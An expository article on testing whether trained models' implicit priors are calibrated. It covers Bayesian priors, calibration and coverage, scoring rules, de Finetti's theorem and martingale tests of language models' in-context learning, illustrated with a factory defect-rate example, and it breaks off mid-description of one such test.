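# Can the inductive biases of trained models be checked for calibration?

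## What inductive bias, priors and calibration mean

Inductive bias is everything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one generalization over another. A learner is any procedure that turns observations into predictions, from a line through points on a graph to a large neural network. Every learner goes beyond what it has observed, and the observations alone do not determine how. Statisticians express the learner's preference as a prior, a probability distribution over possible explanations that is fixed before any data arrive. Engineers rarely write a prior for a neural network, but the network still favours some explanations over others. One can therefore ask what prior its behaviour amounts to (its implicit prior), and whether that prior is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities agree with how often things happen in the world.

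### Why data are not enough

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a counting argument to argue that a learner needs a preference. In its example, an unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict where 0 goes.

Most people would guess 0. Each of the sixteen unseen inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the three cases perfectly. One nineteenth of these rules send 0 to 0, and just as many send it to 9. One of the rules that send 0 to 9 has a fairly short formula, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps around at 19.

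Ebtekar and colleagues do not think "leave the number alone" wins just because it is the simpler rule, or because it comes from a smaller family and so is less likely to fit the data by luck. There are 361 straight-line rules, but there are also 361 cubic rules that begin x³ − 4x², including the odd formula. Favouring the straight lines therefore already assumes a preference. Choosing a low polynomial degree is not a safe general policy either, since it does badly on "round down to the nearest ten", which most people would also call simple.

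This is a finite version of David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies inference from the observed to the unobserved. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the machine-learning answer to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond strict consistency with the training examples. Mitchell also proved that a learner without such a bias cannot do better than memorize. So "bias" is not a criticism here, though a particular bias can still suit a task badly. In an example from the educational site AISafety.info, someone logs how energetic they feel over a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the two outermost lines forever. The resulting curve is decent near the logged points, but further out it shows the person's energy falling without limit. More data would not fix this, because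 energy goes up and down, while almost every curve this procedure can produce keeps rising or falling outside the data.

An inductive bias can rule explanations out or just make them less preferred. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) recommends keeping a very flexible set of possible solutions, with a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit. He argues that this accounts for much of the supposedly strange way neural networks generalize. A prior expresses this kind of soft preference.

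### Writing a preference as a prior

Let θ stand for an explanation, such as a rule, a defect rate, or all of a network's weights. Let y stand for the data. We need only four distributions.

The prior, p(θ), gives each explanation a probability before the data arrive. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability that the data would have if θ were true. Their product is a joint distribution over explanations and data, and fixing y at what the learner actually observed turns it into the posterior:

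p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

The predictive distribution is the forecast for new data. It averages the forecasts of all the explanations, weighting each by its posterior probability. Weighting them by prior probability instead gives the forecast the learner would make before seeing any data.

In the number puzzle, the likelihood is 1 for a rule that fits the observations and 0 for one that does not. Updating rules out those that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so any preference among the remaining rules must come from the prior. If the prior is uniform over all 19^19 rules, each possible output for 0 has probability 1/19 after three observations, and still has probability 1/19 after eighteen. A uniform prior over rules is therefore a strong assumption that the observed outputs carry no information about the unobserved ones, even though it may look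 neutral.

A very small departure from a uniform prior is enough for learning. For example, a prior could put one millionth of the probability on "leave the number alone" and spread the rest evenly over the other rules. The posterior probability of "leave the number alone" would be only 0.7% after three matching cases but 98% after six, because each match rules out eighteen nineteenths of the remaining alternatives.

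Practitioners often express their preferences as penalties, which translate directly into priors. Weight decay, a common one, adds c|θ|², a constant times the sum of the squared weights, to the training error J(θ). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that if J is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, then minimizing J(θ) + c|θ|² is the same as maximizing e^(−J(θ)) · e^(−c|θ|²). The first factor is the likelihood and the second is a Gaussian prior centred on zero. When a network learns to tell cats from dogs, this prior can keep it from learning a false pattern such as "white animals are dogs". The pattern improves the fit on only a few pictures, the white dogs, and that gain can be smaller than the added penalty for the larger weights it needs.

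The translation is incomplete because training with a penalty gives a single best setting of the weights, whereas a posterior keeps all of them and expresses uncertainty through its spread. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) argues against treating the prior as only a penalty, and also questions the choice of a Gaussian. The Gaussian prior has its highest density where all the weights are zero, and a network with those weights usually fits very badly. A prior over weights can therefore look reasonable without giving a reasonable prior over what the network does.

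Conversely, Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior is a preference for simplicity in some language. That language is a code that gives an explanation of probability p a description of length log(1/p), so more probable explanations have shorter descriptions. The claim "this network prefers simple functions" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the language. Even if the completed claim is true, the world may not be simple in that language.

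In a neural network, much of the preference comes from the architecture and the training procedure rather than from a penalty that someone chose. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) interprets these biases, in Bayesian terms, as assumptions about the desired function made before any observation. In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) measure how much bias a task needs. They take a distribution over candidate models, find the probability that a random draw reaches a target error on test data, and take the negative logarithm. If one draw in 1,024 succeeds, the task needs ten bits of bias beyond what the distribution already supplies. They found that tasks with higher-dimensional inputs need more, and that neural networks have a great deal of bias compared with other flexible model classes. The measure depends only on how much probability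 the distribution gives to models that reach the target error, so a prior can do well on it and still have probabilities that match no frequency in the world.

### Calibration, for forecasts and for priors

A forecaster is calibrated if, of the events to which she gives a probability of 70%, about 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability she uses. More formally, p(x) is the forecast in situation x, and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, require the average of y over all cases with p(x) = v to equal v, for every value v that the forecaster uses. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that calibration guarantees little about any single event. If calibrated forecasts give each of 100 events a probability of 0.6, roughly 60 will occur, but you can't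 tell from the forecasts which ones. These forecasts are enough for someone who earns the same from each event, but much less useful to anyone else.

It is also easy to be calibrated without being informative. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. And calibration holds only on average over some population. Gopalan and Hu imagine a disease predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but wrong for those with a certain medical history, who are too few for the errors to show in the average.

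The same dependence applies even more strongly to priors. A prior gives probabilities to explanations, but only one explanation is true in any one problem, so these probabilities can be compared with frequencies only across many problems. A calibrated prior is therefore one whose probabilities match how often each explanation is true in a stated population of tasks, the reference population. Statisticians have long compared Bayesian probabilities with real frequencies, and *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) and *Calibrated Bayes* (Little, 2006) argued for making this comparison part of ordinary practice.

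Suppose that the true θ is drawn from a prior of this kind, that the data y then come from the likelihood p(y | θ), and that the learner exactly computes a 90% posterior interval, a range that holds 90% of the posterior probability. Over many repetitions, the interval contains the true θ 90% of the time. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as true by construction. The pairs (θ, y) come from the joint distribution p(θ)p(y | θ), which equals p(y)p(θ | y). Among repetitions that produce the same y, the true values of θ therefore follow the posterior p(θ | y), so 90% of them lie inside the interval for that y. Because this holds for every y, it also holds on average over all of them.

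Coverage is guaranteed only on average over the prior. Let C(θ) be the share of datasets whose interval contains the truth when the true value is θ. For 90% intervals, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, prove that the average of C(θ), weighted by the prior, is exactly 90%. At a single value, C(θ) can be much higher or lower. They mention problems in which 95% intervals never contain certain true values. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also distinguish average coverage from coverage at a single value. A prior therefore passes a calibration check if the results are right at the stated rate across a population, though they may be right less often for unusual members of it.

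Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, simulated 500,000 studies of possible causes of disease to measure how a mismatch between the prior and the population affects interval coverage. In 85% of the studies the true effect came from a narrow distribution around zero, and in the rest from one eight times as wide. Bayesian 95% intervals with exactly that prior covered the truth 95.0% of the time, and were about half as long as conventional confidence intervals, which use no prior. Coverage fell to 89.8% with a prior that put too much weight on small effects, and rose to 97.3% with one that made large effects too common and too large. Gustafson and Greenland judge these errors modest, at least in this example, but the second prior only made the intervals longer than necessary, while the first made them miss the truth more than twice as often as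 the nominal 5%.

The learner cannot find such a fault by consulting its own probabilities, so evidence about the prior has to come from outside. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a forecaster who makes predictions in sequence and obeys the laws of probability must give probability one to being calibrated in the long run, whatever the prior. He regarded this as an embarrassment for the theory, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it.

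### A worked example: defect rates in factories

Suppose a learner inspects parts from many factories and estimates each factory's defect rate θ, the share of its parts that are faulty. It starts from the prior Beta(2,2) for every factory. For positive numbers a and b, the distribution Beta(a,b) has density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1−θ)^(b−1) on the range from 0 to 1, and its mean is a/(a+b). Beta(2,2) is a symmetrical hump around 50%, but the factories' actual defect rates follow Beta(1,9), which is highest at zero and has a mean of 10%. The factories are the reference population, and Beta(1,9) is the calibrated prior for it.

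If a factory's sample contains r defects among n parts, the likelihood is proportional to θ^r(1−θ)^(n−r). Multiplying by the prior gives another beta distribution, Beta(a + r, b + n − r), with mean

(a + r) / (a + b + n).

The prior thus acts like a batch of a + b imaginary parts, a of them defective, which the learner adds to the real ones. (Dawid's article has the case a = b = 1, a uniform prior, where the forecast after r successes in n trials is (r + 1)/(n + 2).)

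| Sample from one factory | Estimate from Beta(2,2) | Estimate from Beta(1,9) |
|---|---|---|
| No parts yet | 2/4 = 50% | 1/10 = 10% |
| 10 parts, no defects | 2/14 = 14% | 1/20 = 5% |
| 1,000 parts, 50 defects | 52/1,004 = 5.2% | 51/1,010 = 5.0% |

After ten clean parts, the learner's estimate is nearly three times too high. The central 90% of its posterior runs from 2.8% to 31.6%, while the right prior gives 0.3% to 14.6%. In the 47% of factories whose first ten parts are all clean, the learner's interval contains the true defect rate only 58% of the time, instead of 90%. Across all samples of ten, with any number of defects, the figure is still only about 60%.

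After 1,000 parts the disagreement has almost disappeared. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed defect rate, and the prior's share of the weight is (a + b)/(a + b + n). For the learner, this share is 4/14, or 29%, after ten parts and 0.4% after a thousand. The same pattern holds more generally. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) recounts Hartigan's 1966 result that, in standard problems, an interval's stated coverage differs from its actual coverage by less than some constant divided by n, even when the truth stays fixed at one value. The prior must not exclude the truth, however. A learner that gave zero probability to every defect rate below 10% would never arrive at 5%, however many parts it saw.

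So a wrong prior leads to wrong conclusions mainly where data are scarce. Checking the prior itself requires data from many factories. A million parts from one factory would show that factory's defect rate almost exactly, but almost nothing about whether Beta(2,2) describes factories in general. Ten parts from each of a thousand factories would show far more. A model trained on a large dataset can still be misled by a wrong prior if little of that data bears on the question at hand.

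### Three questions about a model's prior

The factory learner has a prior because someone gave it one, but a trained network may not have one, and whether it does is an empirical question. For example, a learner might estimate a defect rate of 14% after ten clean parts and 20% after ten more clean parts. No prior over a fixed defect rate produces that sequence, because under any such prior, further clean parts can never raise the estimate. This learner therefore has no prior to check for calibration.

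Statisticians use simulation-based calibration to test whether a model computes correctly with the prior it has. Bayesian calculations often take too much computation to do exactly, and approximations tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) put the test into its current form in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. The tester draws a true value from the model's own prior, simulates data from it, runs the algorithm to get a set of posterior samples, and records where the true value ranks among them. If the computation is exact, every rank is equally common over many rounds. If the true value falls at the extremes too often, the computed posteriors are too narrow. Cai and colleagues showed that a tester can also use these simulations to correct the posteriors. They deliberately shrank a posterior to a third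 of its proper width and recovered a correction factor of 3.08 from the simulations alone.

The factory learner would pass this test. Its simulated factories would come from Beta(2,2) and its arithmetic is exact, so its 90% intervals would contain the simulated truth 90% of the time. Talts and colleagues state explicitly that the procedure validates only the computation, which is easy to forget because its name includes the word "calibration".

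The factory learner's prior does not match the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has this kind of failure in mind when he argues that neural networks use the wrong prior. A model with the wrong prior can still give a good answer on one problem, because errors can cancel. Suppose the factory learner also had a bug that made it count every part three times. After ten clean parts it would estimate 2/34, or 5.9%, which is close to the correct 5%, even though both its prior and its arithmetic were wrong.

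Even a prior that matches perfectly has only been matched to past tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues repeat their counting argument with whole problems in place of single observations, and again find that past problems, however many, are compatible with every possibility for the next one. Someone who works out Beta(1,9) from a thousand factories and applies it to the next assumes that the next factory resembles the others. That is often a sensible assumption, but the thousand factories do not prove it.

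## Deciding what a calibrated prior would be

Testing a prior requires choosing which probability distribution to treat as the prior and which cases to take the frequencies from. The first choice is easy for the factory learner, because its prior is explicitly Beta(2,2). For a trained network, "the prior" could reasonably mean any of at least four distributions. The choice of cases is open even in the factory example.

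### Which distribution is the prior?

A neural network starts with random weights, and each setting of the weights computes a function from inputs to outputs. Drawing the weights at random therefore gives a distribution over functions, which is the untrained network's prior. This prior is easy to sample, but it leaves out any inductive bias that training adds.

The prior of the whole training procedure includes those preferences. It depends on the architecture, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), any penalties, and when training stops. Nobody can draw from it directly, so a tester has to train the network on many datasets and work out which prior, if any, would have led an exact Bayesian to the same predictions.

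A large language model can also learn from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. In this case, the prior is what the model would predict before the first example. That prior includes everything training put into the weights, as well as the wording of the input. For example, the model ought to start from different priors for a question about "a factory" and a question about "a factory that has just recalled its products".

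Finally, a designer may have chosen a prior on purpose. To build a prior-data fitted network, or PFN, the designer writes a program that generates synthetic datasets, then trains a network to make predictions on them. The program defines an explicit prior, and the network approximates Bayesian prediction under it.

These distributions can differ within one system. Suppose a designer builds a PFN for factory inspectors, and the program draws its defect rates from Beta(2,2). If training goes well, the network will estimate 14% after ten clean parts, like the learner in the running example. Sampling the untrained network would not explain that figure. The fault is in one line of the program, which the designer can correct before retraining. If the program already draws from Beta(1,9) and the network still estimates 14%, then the designer's prior is fine but the network failed to learn it in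 training. A language model with the same wrong estimate has no such line to correct, though a user could state typical defect rates in the input.

### Which cases supply the frequencies?

One source for a calibrated prior is past datasets, such as a few hundred tables that researchers have already analysed. These are real problems, but people chose to collect and publish them, often because they contained something interesting. Another source is published frequencies for quantities such as human lifespans. A model's prior can be compared with these directly, but only for the quantities that someone has tabulated. Users mostly care about future cases, which nobody can sample, so any judgment about calibration on those cases has to rely on past evidence and assume that the future will resemble the past.

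A prior can be calibrated for one population and wrong for a closely related one. Suppose a country's factories are all the same size and their defect rates follow Beta(1,9) exactly. An inspector who visits factories at random can use this prior and get calibrated results. Her colleague visits a factory only when a customer complains about a defective part. A factory with twice the defect rate attracts twice as many complaints, so the colleague's visits are weighted by the defect rate θ. Multiplying the density of Beta(1,9) by θ and normalizing gives Beta(2,9), which has a mean of 18%. After ten clean parts, the colleague should estimate a defect rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, while the first inspector should estimate 5%. If the colleague used Beta(1,9) anyway, her 90% interval after ten clean parts would contain the true defect rate only 81% of the time. In nearly all the misses, the true rate would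 be above the interval.

Even Beta(2,2) would be calibrated for some population. One example might be production lines in their first week, if their defect rates happened to form a hump around 50%.

The calibrated prior also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose nine small factories each have a defect rate of 10%, and one large factory, which makes as many parts as the other nine combined, has a rate of 2%. The average defect rate across factories is 9.2%, but a customer who buys one part at random has a 6% chance of getting a defective one. A calibrated prior for factories would therefore differ from one for purchases.

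For some events it is hard to name any population. In the comments on Gelman (2026), *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader named Phil asked what set of events could give a frequency for the success of the next crewed flight around the moon. Another reader, Ram, suggested collecting comparable events, recording their relevant features, and fitting a model that turns those features into a probability. Phil answered that picking the comparable events (perhaps early Apollo, Soyuz, Space Shuttle and SpaceX flights) is at least as subjective as picking a prior. It does take judgement, but once someone has listed the flights, other people can dispute the list and count the failures on it.

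### Calibrated Bayes

Calibrated Bayes is the view that statisticians should use Bayes' theorem to draw conclusions from a model, and frequencies to decide whether to trust it. Little credits this view mainly to George Box's 1980 article on scientific modelling and Rubin's 1984 article.

The first example has seven measurements with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% interval for the true mean is 1 ± 0.92. If the statistician learns that the instrument's true standard deviation is 1.5, the interval widens to 1 ± 1.11. If she learns only that it is greater than 1.5, the usual interval of 1 ± 0.92 still has exact 95% coverage, but using it would mean that a worse instrument gives a more precise answer than one whose standard deviation is exactly 1.5. Little says he knows of no interval with exact coverage that takes proper account of the new information. Bayes' theorem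 with a conventional prior gives 1 ± 1.45, which is at least wider than 1 ± 1.11, as it should be.

In the other example, Hansen, Madow and Tepping simulated surveys in which some groups were more likely to be selected than others. A model that ignored the groups gave seriously biased estimates, even when a standard diagnostic check suggested that the model was plausible. Applying Bayes' theorem would not correct this bias, because the theorem takes the model as given.

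Box factored the joint distribution of data and explanations as p(y, θ) = p(y) p(θ | y). He used the posterior, p(θ | y), for estimation and p(y), the probability the model gave the data in advance, for criticizing the model. Using p(y) this way is the basis of the prior predictive check. Rubin preferred the posterior predictive check, which simulates new data from the fitted model. In a sentence quoted by Little, he asked applied statisticians to follow Bayes in principle but to be "calibrated to the real world in practice".

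Gelman restates the position by distinguishing Bayesian statistics, which produces inferences from data and assumptions, from frequentist statistics, which evaluates inferences wherever they came from. For comparing methods, he writes, frequentist evaluation "is the only game in town". Averaging over the prior that a method assumes gives perfect calibration, which is of little interest. An informative evaluation uses a different distribution of true values, a single plausible value, or a different model of how the data arise. Gelman adds that evaluations also rest on assumptions, which can be bad. For example, he dislikes the classical corrections for multiple comparisons because they guard against a world in which every true effect is exactly zero.

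Rubin (2019), in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, also considers how realistic the evaluation should be. He recommends judging a Bayesian procedure in situations more general than the ones it assumes. The evaluator lists possible truths, simulates many datasets under each, and records how often the interval contains the truth. With a Beta(1,9) prior and samples of ten parts, 90% intervals contain the true defect rate 99% of the time in a factory with a 5% rate, but only 62% of the time in a factory with a 30% rate. The average across factories is still 90%, because only 4% of them have rates above 30%.

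This procedure fails the statistician Jerzy Neyman's standard for a confidence interval, which requires at least 90% coverage under every possible truth. Rubin suggests concentrating on the truths that could plausibly have produced the observed data. If a factory's defect rate were 30%, ten parts would all be clean less than 3% of the time, so an inspector who has just seen ten clean parts need not worry much about coverage at that rate.

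### The subjectivist objection

Subjectivists object to requiring calibration at all. In their view, a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets the person would regard as fair. They require only coherence, which means roughly that no combination of those bets is certain to lose money. Coherence requires the person's degrees of belief to follow the laws of probability, but not to match any frequency.

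Joseph Kadane defended this view in a comment published with Dawid's article on the well-calibrated Bayesian. He pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent, although he expected the weather to surprise that person soon. Kadane also asked what finite run of results should persuade a forecaster that she is miscalibrated. Her prior already specifies how she will respond to every possible sequence of data, so she has no reason to respond differently when one occurs.

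Kadane is right about what coherence requires, but people who rely on someone else's probabilities want to know how often the predicted events happen, and coherence doesn't show this. His objection is even weaker for a trained network, since there may be no person whose beliefs its prior expresses. Dawid made a similar point about statistical systems for medical diagnosis, which people use tentatively and modify or discard once the predictions clearly conflict with reality. He thought subjectivists should treat their own probabilities the same way, though he admitted that this breaks the rules of coherence and doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

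### Why long-run calibration proves little

Three results show how little we can learn about a forecaster from the obvious test of comparing her predictions over a long period with what happened.

The first is Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster must be certain of her own long-run calibration. Let p be her forecast for tomorrow, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Her forecast is her expectation of y given everything she knows today, so by her own probabilities the error y − p averages zero, whatever has happened so far. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. The argument also works for a subset of days, such as those with forecasts near 30%, as long as whether a day is included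 does not depend on that day's weather.

Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own. Suppose that each day she states a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not, and that over many years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. She must regard this as an extraordinary coincidence, and still give a probability of 50% that tomorrow's maximum will exceed the temperature she states.

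Dawid also showed that, broadly speaking, such a forecaster will be calibrated if her model includes the truth and her prior does not exclude it. The factory learner meets this condition. If it inspects a single factory with a defect rate of 5%, its forecasts settle near 5%, and a long record will look well calibrated even though Beta(2,2) is the wrong prior for factories. To detect the wrong prior, a tester needs the early forecasts from many factories.

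A long record can expose other faults if the tester selects cases well. For example, if defective parts come in runs, the learner's average forecast may match the overall defect rate even though its forecasts for parts right after a defective one are far too low.

Dawid wondered whether some prior could be calibrated for every possible sequence of events, and thought it doubtful. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. A simple form of the argument appears in V'yugin (2008), *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*. An opponent works out each forecast in advance and makes the event happen exactly when its forecast probability is below 50%. Here is what the opponent would do to the factory learner, which forecasts (2 + r)/(4 + n) after r defects in n parts:

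| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of a defect | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 50% | 44% |
| Outcome | sound | defective | sound | defective | sound | defective |

The pattern continues forever, with a sound part whenever the learner forecasts 50% and a defective part whenever it forecasts less. A rule that expected alternation would predict this sequence perfectly, but the opponent could work out that rule's forecasts too and choose a different sequence. In general, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. At least one of the two groups of forecasts, those below 50% and those at or above it, continues forever, and the forecasts in that group differ from the event's frequency by about 50 percentage points or more. In Oakes's own version, the outcomes are random, with a probability that depends on the forecast and always differs from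 it.

The opponent's method requires knowing the exact forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who picks her forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence, even if she knows nothing about what she is forecasting. Suppose she switches at random between 49% and 51%, and the opponent must choose the outcome before seeing her forecast. He can no longer make the event happen after every 49% and never after 51%. If he makes it happen half the time, both forecasts are about right, and if he makes it happen more often, she can raise her forecasts.

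*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who decides whether it rains. The number of days and the list of permitted forecasts are fixed. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including any randomization in it, she could calculate the true probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted forecast, and be nearly calibrated. Every strategy therefore has a good reply, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single randomized reply does equally well against all of them. This step is surprising because having a good reply to each strategy does not normally mean that one reply works against them all. It does here because the game is finite and the players can randomize. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days suffice for an error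 of 10 percentage points and a million for one point.

A stricter test does not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011) describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a result after a finite number of days and that anyone who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass. For every such test, a forecaster who knows how the test works but nothing about the subject has a randomized strategy that is just as likely to pass, whatever happens. The reasoning again treats forecasting as a game, whereas ordinary models do not use these strategies and a factory does not choose its defects to make an inspector's forecasts fail. Even so, passing a calibration test is no evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the subject.

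### Scoring the forecasts

A useful test therefore needs a stated population of cases and a score that rewards forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. A proper scoring rule provides such a score. It assigns a loss to each forecast once the outcome is known, and the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Two examples are the Brier score, (p − y)², and log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

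The absolute error |p − y| is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable, because it rewards exaggerated forecasts. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has one of only 0.30.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that the Brier score and log loss both split into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies. The refinement part measures how much outcomes vary among cases with the same forecast. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones, is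 miscalibrated but scores 0.0625, which is better than the second.

The factory example gives a less extreme comparison. Each forecaster in the table below predicts whether the next part from a factory will be defective, and the factories' defect rates follow Beta(1,9). The first forecaster inspects no parts, while the other two inspect ten before predicting and find r defects. The figures are averages over all factories and use natural logarithms.

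| Forecast | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| From Beta(1,9): (1 + r)/20 | 0 | 0.0859 | 0.0859 | 0.305 |
| From Beta(2,2): (2 + r)/14 | 0.0138 | 0.0859 | 0.0997 | 0.354 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, and only the scores show that the second knows more. The second scores only slightly better because ten parts give little information about a factory. The learner with the wrong prior sees the same ten parts and distinguishes between the factories equally well, but it scores worse than the forecaster who never looks at a part.

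The choice of proper scoring rule depends on the consequences of errors. Foster and Hart (2026) point out in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision under uncertainty creates its own proper scoring rule, in which the score is the loss from acting on the forecast. Suppose a buyer inspects ten parts from each factory and rejects the factory when the forecast chance of a defect is above 8%. With a Beta(1,9) prior, the buyer accepts factories whose ten parts were all clean. With Beta(2,2), the lowest possible forecast after ten parts is 14%, so the buyer rejects every factory regardless of what the inspection finds.

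Foster and Hart also prove that forecasts whose calibration error tends to zero under the Brier score do equally well under every bounded proper rule. Log loss is unbounded, so the result does not cover it. If a forecaster gives a probability of zero to something that happens once in a million cases, her average Brier score is only a trillionth worse than if she had forecast the true rate, but her log loss is infinite. An infinite penalty is often appropriate for testing priors, because a learner can never recover from a prior that gives the truth zero probability.

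Log loss is also useful here because its sum over a sequence of forecasts equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the prior gave the whole sequence in advance. Beta(1,9) gives ten clean parts in a row a probability of 47%, which is how often they occur, so its total log loss for that sequence is 0.75. Beta(2,2) gives them 3.8%, for a total of 3.26. Most of the difference comes from the first few parts, where the prior matters most.

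A miscalibrated forecaster can often improve without a new prior. Foster and Hart (2022) prove that it can do so by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecast was the same. In the long run, this removes the calibration part of the Brier score without changing the refinement part, whatever the sequence of events. For the factory learner, it would change the 14% forecast to 5% and lower the Brier score from 0.0997 to 0.0859. But the correction applies only to forecasts that have come up many times before. After twenty clean parts, the learner would forecast 8.3% when the right answer is 3.3%, and it would need a new correction because its prior would still be Beta(2,2).

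## Testing whether the model behaves as if it had a prior

A tester sees only a trained network's forecasts and has to work out whether any prior could have produced them. A theorem about the order of observations makes this testable.

### De Finetti's theorem

Forecasts are exchangeable if the order of the observations does not change their joint probability. The factory learner's forecasts have this property. The learner gives the first part a 1/2 chance of being defective and, after a defective part, gives the next one a 2/5 chance of being sound, so "defective, sound" has probability 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5. "Sound, defective" has the same probability, also 1/2 × 2/5.

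The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1929 that a Bayesian model with a fixed unknown rate is the only way to get this property. If a rule for forecasting an unending series of yes-or-no events is exchangeable, then there is a prior π over a rate θ such that every sequence of n events with r successes has probability

∫ θ^r (1 − θ)^(n−r) π(θ) dθ.

This is the probability that a Bayesian with prior π would assign to the sequence, and it determines every forecast. The rule therefore behaves exactly as if it started from π and applied Bayes' theorem, even if it contains nothing that resembles a prior.

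To see why, suppose a very long sequence of N parts contains R defective ones. If every order is equally likely, the first few parts are like a handful drawn from a box of R defective parts and N − R sound ones. Because the box is huge, removing a few parts hardly changes the proportion of defective ones, so the draws are almost independent, with a defect rate of R/N. The forecasting rule implies a probability for each value of R/N, and as N grows, those probabilities converge to the prior.

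The theorem requires an unending sequence. If a box holds one sound part and one defective part, the two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But the two draws can never be of the same kind, whereas every prior over a fixed defect rate gives that outcome some probability. For richer data, such as pairs of inputs and outputs, a version of the theorem holds with a probability distribution in place of the rate θ.

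Ordinary text is not exchangeable, since shuffling the words of a sentence changes its meaning. The theorem is relevant to a language model when the prompt contains a list whose order should not matter, such as coin flips or patient records. Even a list of fifty flips can have too many possible orders to check them all, so it is easier to test a consequence of exchangeability.

### The martingale property

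Suppose a model has seen n coin flips. If its forecasts are exchangeable, swapping flip n + 1 with a later flip changes no probabilities, so the model must give both the same chance of heads. To get its forecast for the later flip, one lets the model generate the flips in between, reads off its new forecast, and averages over many such continuations. That average must equal the forecast it started with:

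average of p(heads | real flips and imagined flips) = p(heads | real flips).

Under the martingale property, imagined coin flips should not change the forecast on average, because they contain no new information, though any particular set of them may change it.

For example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen seven heads in ten flips forecasts heads with probability 8/12, or 2/3. An imagined head would raise this to 9/13, and an imagined tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts average 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3, the same as before. Suppose instead that a model forecasts 50% now, 56% after a head, and 48% after a tail. Its average forecast after one imagined flip is 52% rather than 50%, so no prior over a fixed rate can account for it.

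A model can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. Consider a rule that starts by forecasting a 50% chance of heads and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome, to 55% after a head or 45% after a tail. The expected next forecast is still 50%, and at every later step it likewise equals the current forecast. But the order of the flips matters, because the rule forecasts 49.5% after a head and then a tail, and 50.5% after a tail and then a head. If it keeps updating on flips sampled from its own forecasts, its forecast approaches either 0% or 100%, as if every coin had two heads or two tails. Passing a martingale test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for having a prior of the usual kind.

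### Testing language models on their own continuations

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the property into a test. They motivate it with a drug trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, the company uses a language model to fill in the remaining 50 outcomes repeatedly, then decides from the results whether to continue. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates more patients, the decision depends partly on outcomes the model made up.

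In the simplest version, the testers tell the model that the data are independent flips of a coin with an unknown probability of landing on 1, and then list 50 real flips. The model generates further flips one at a time, and each is added to the prompt before the next is generated. The testers collect 200 continuations, reshuffling the real flips for each one, then discard outliers and compute two statistics.

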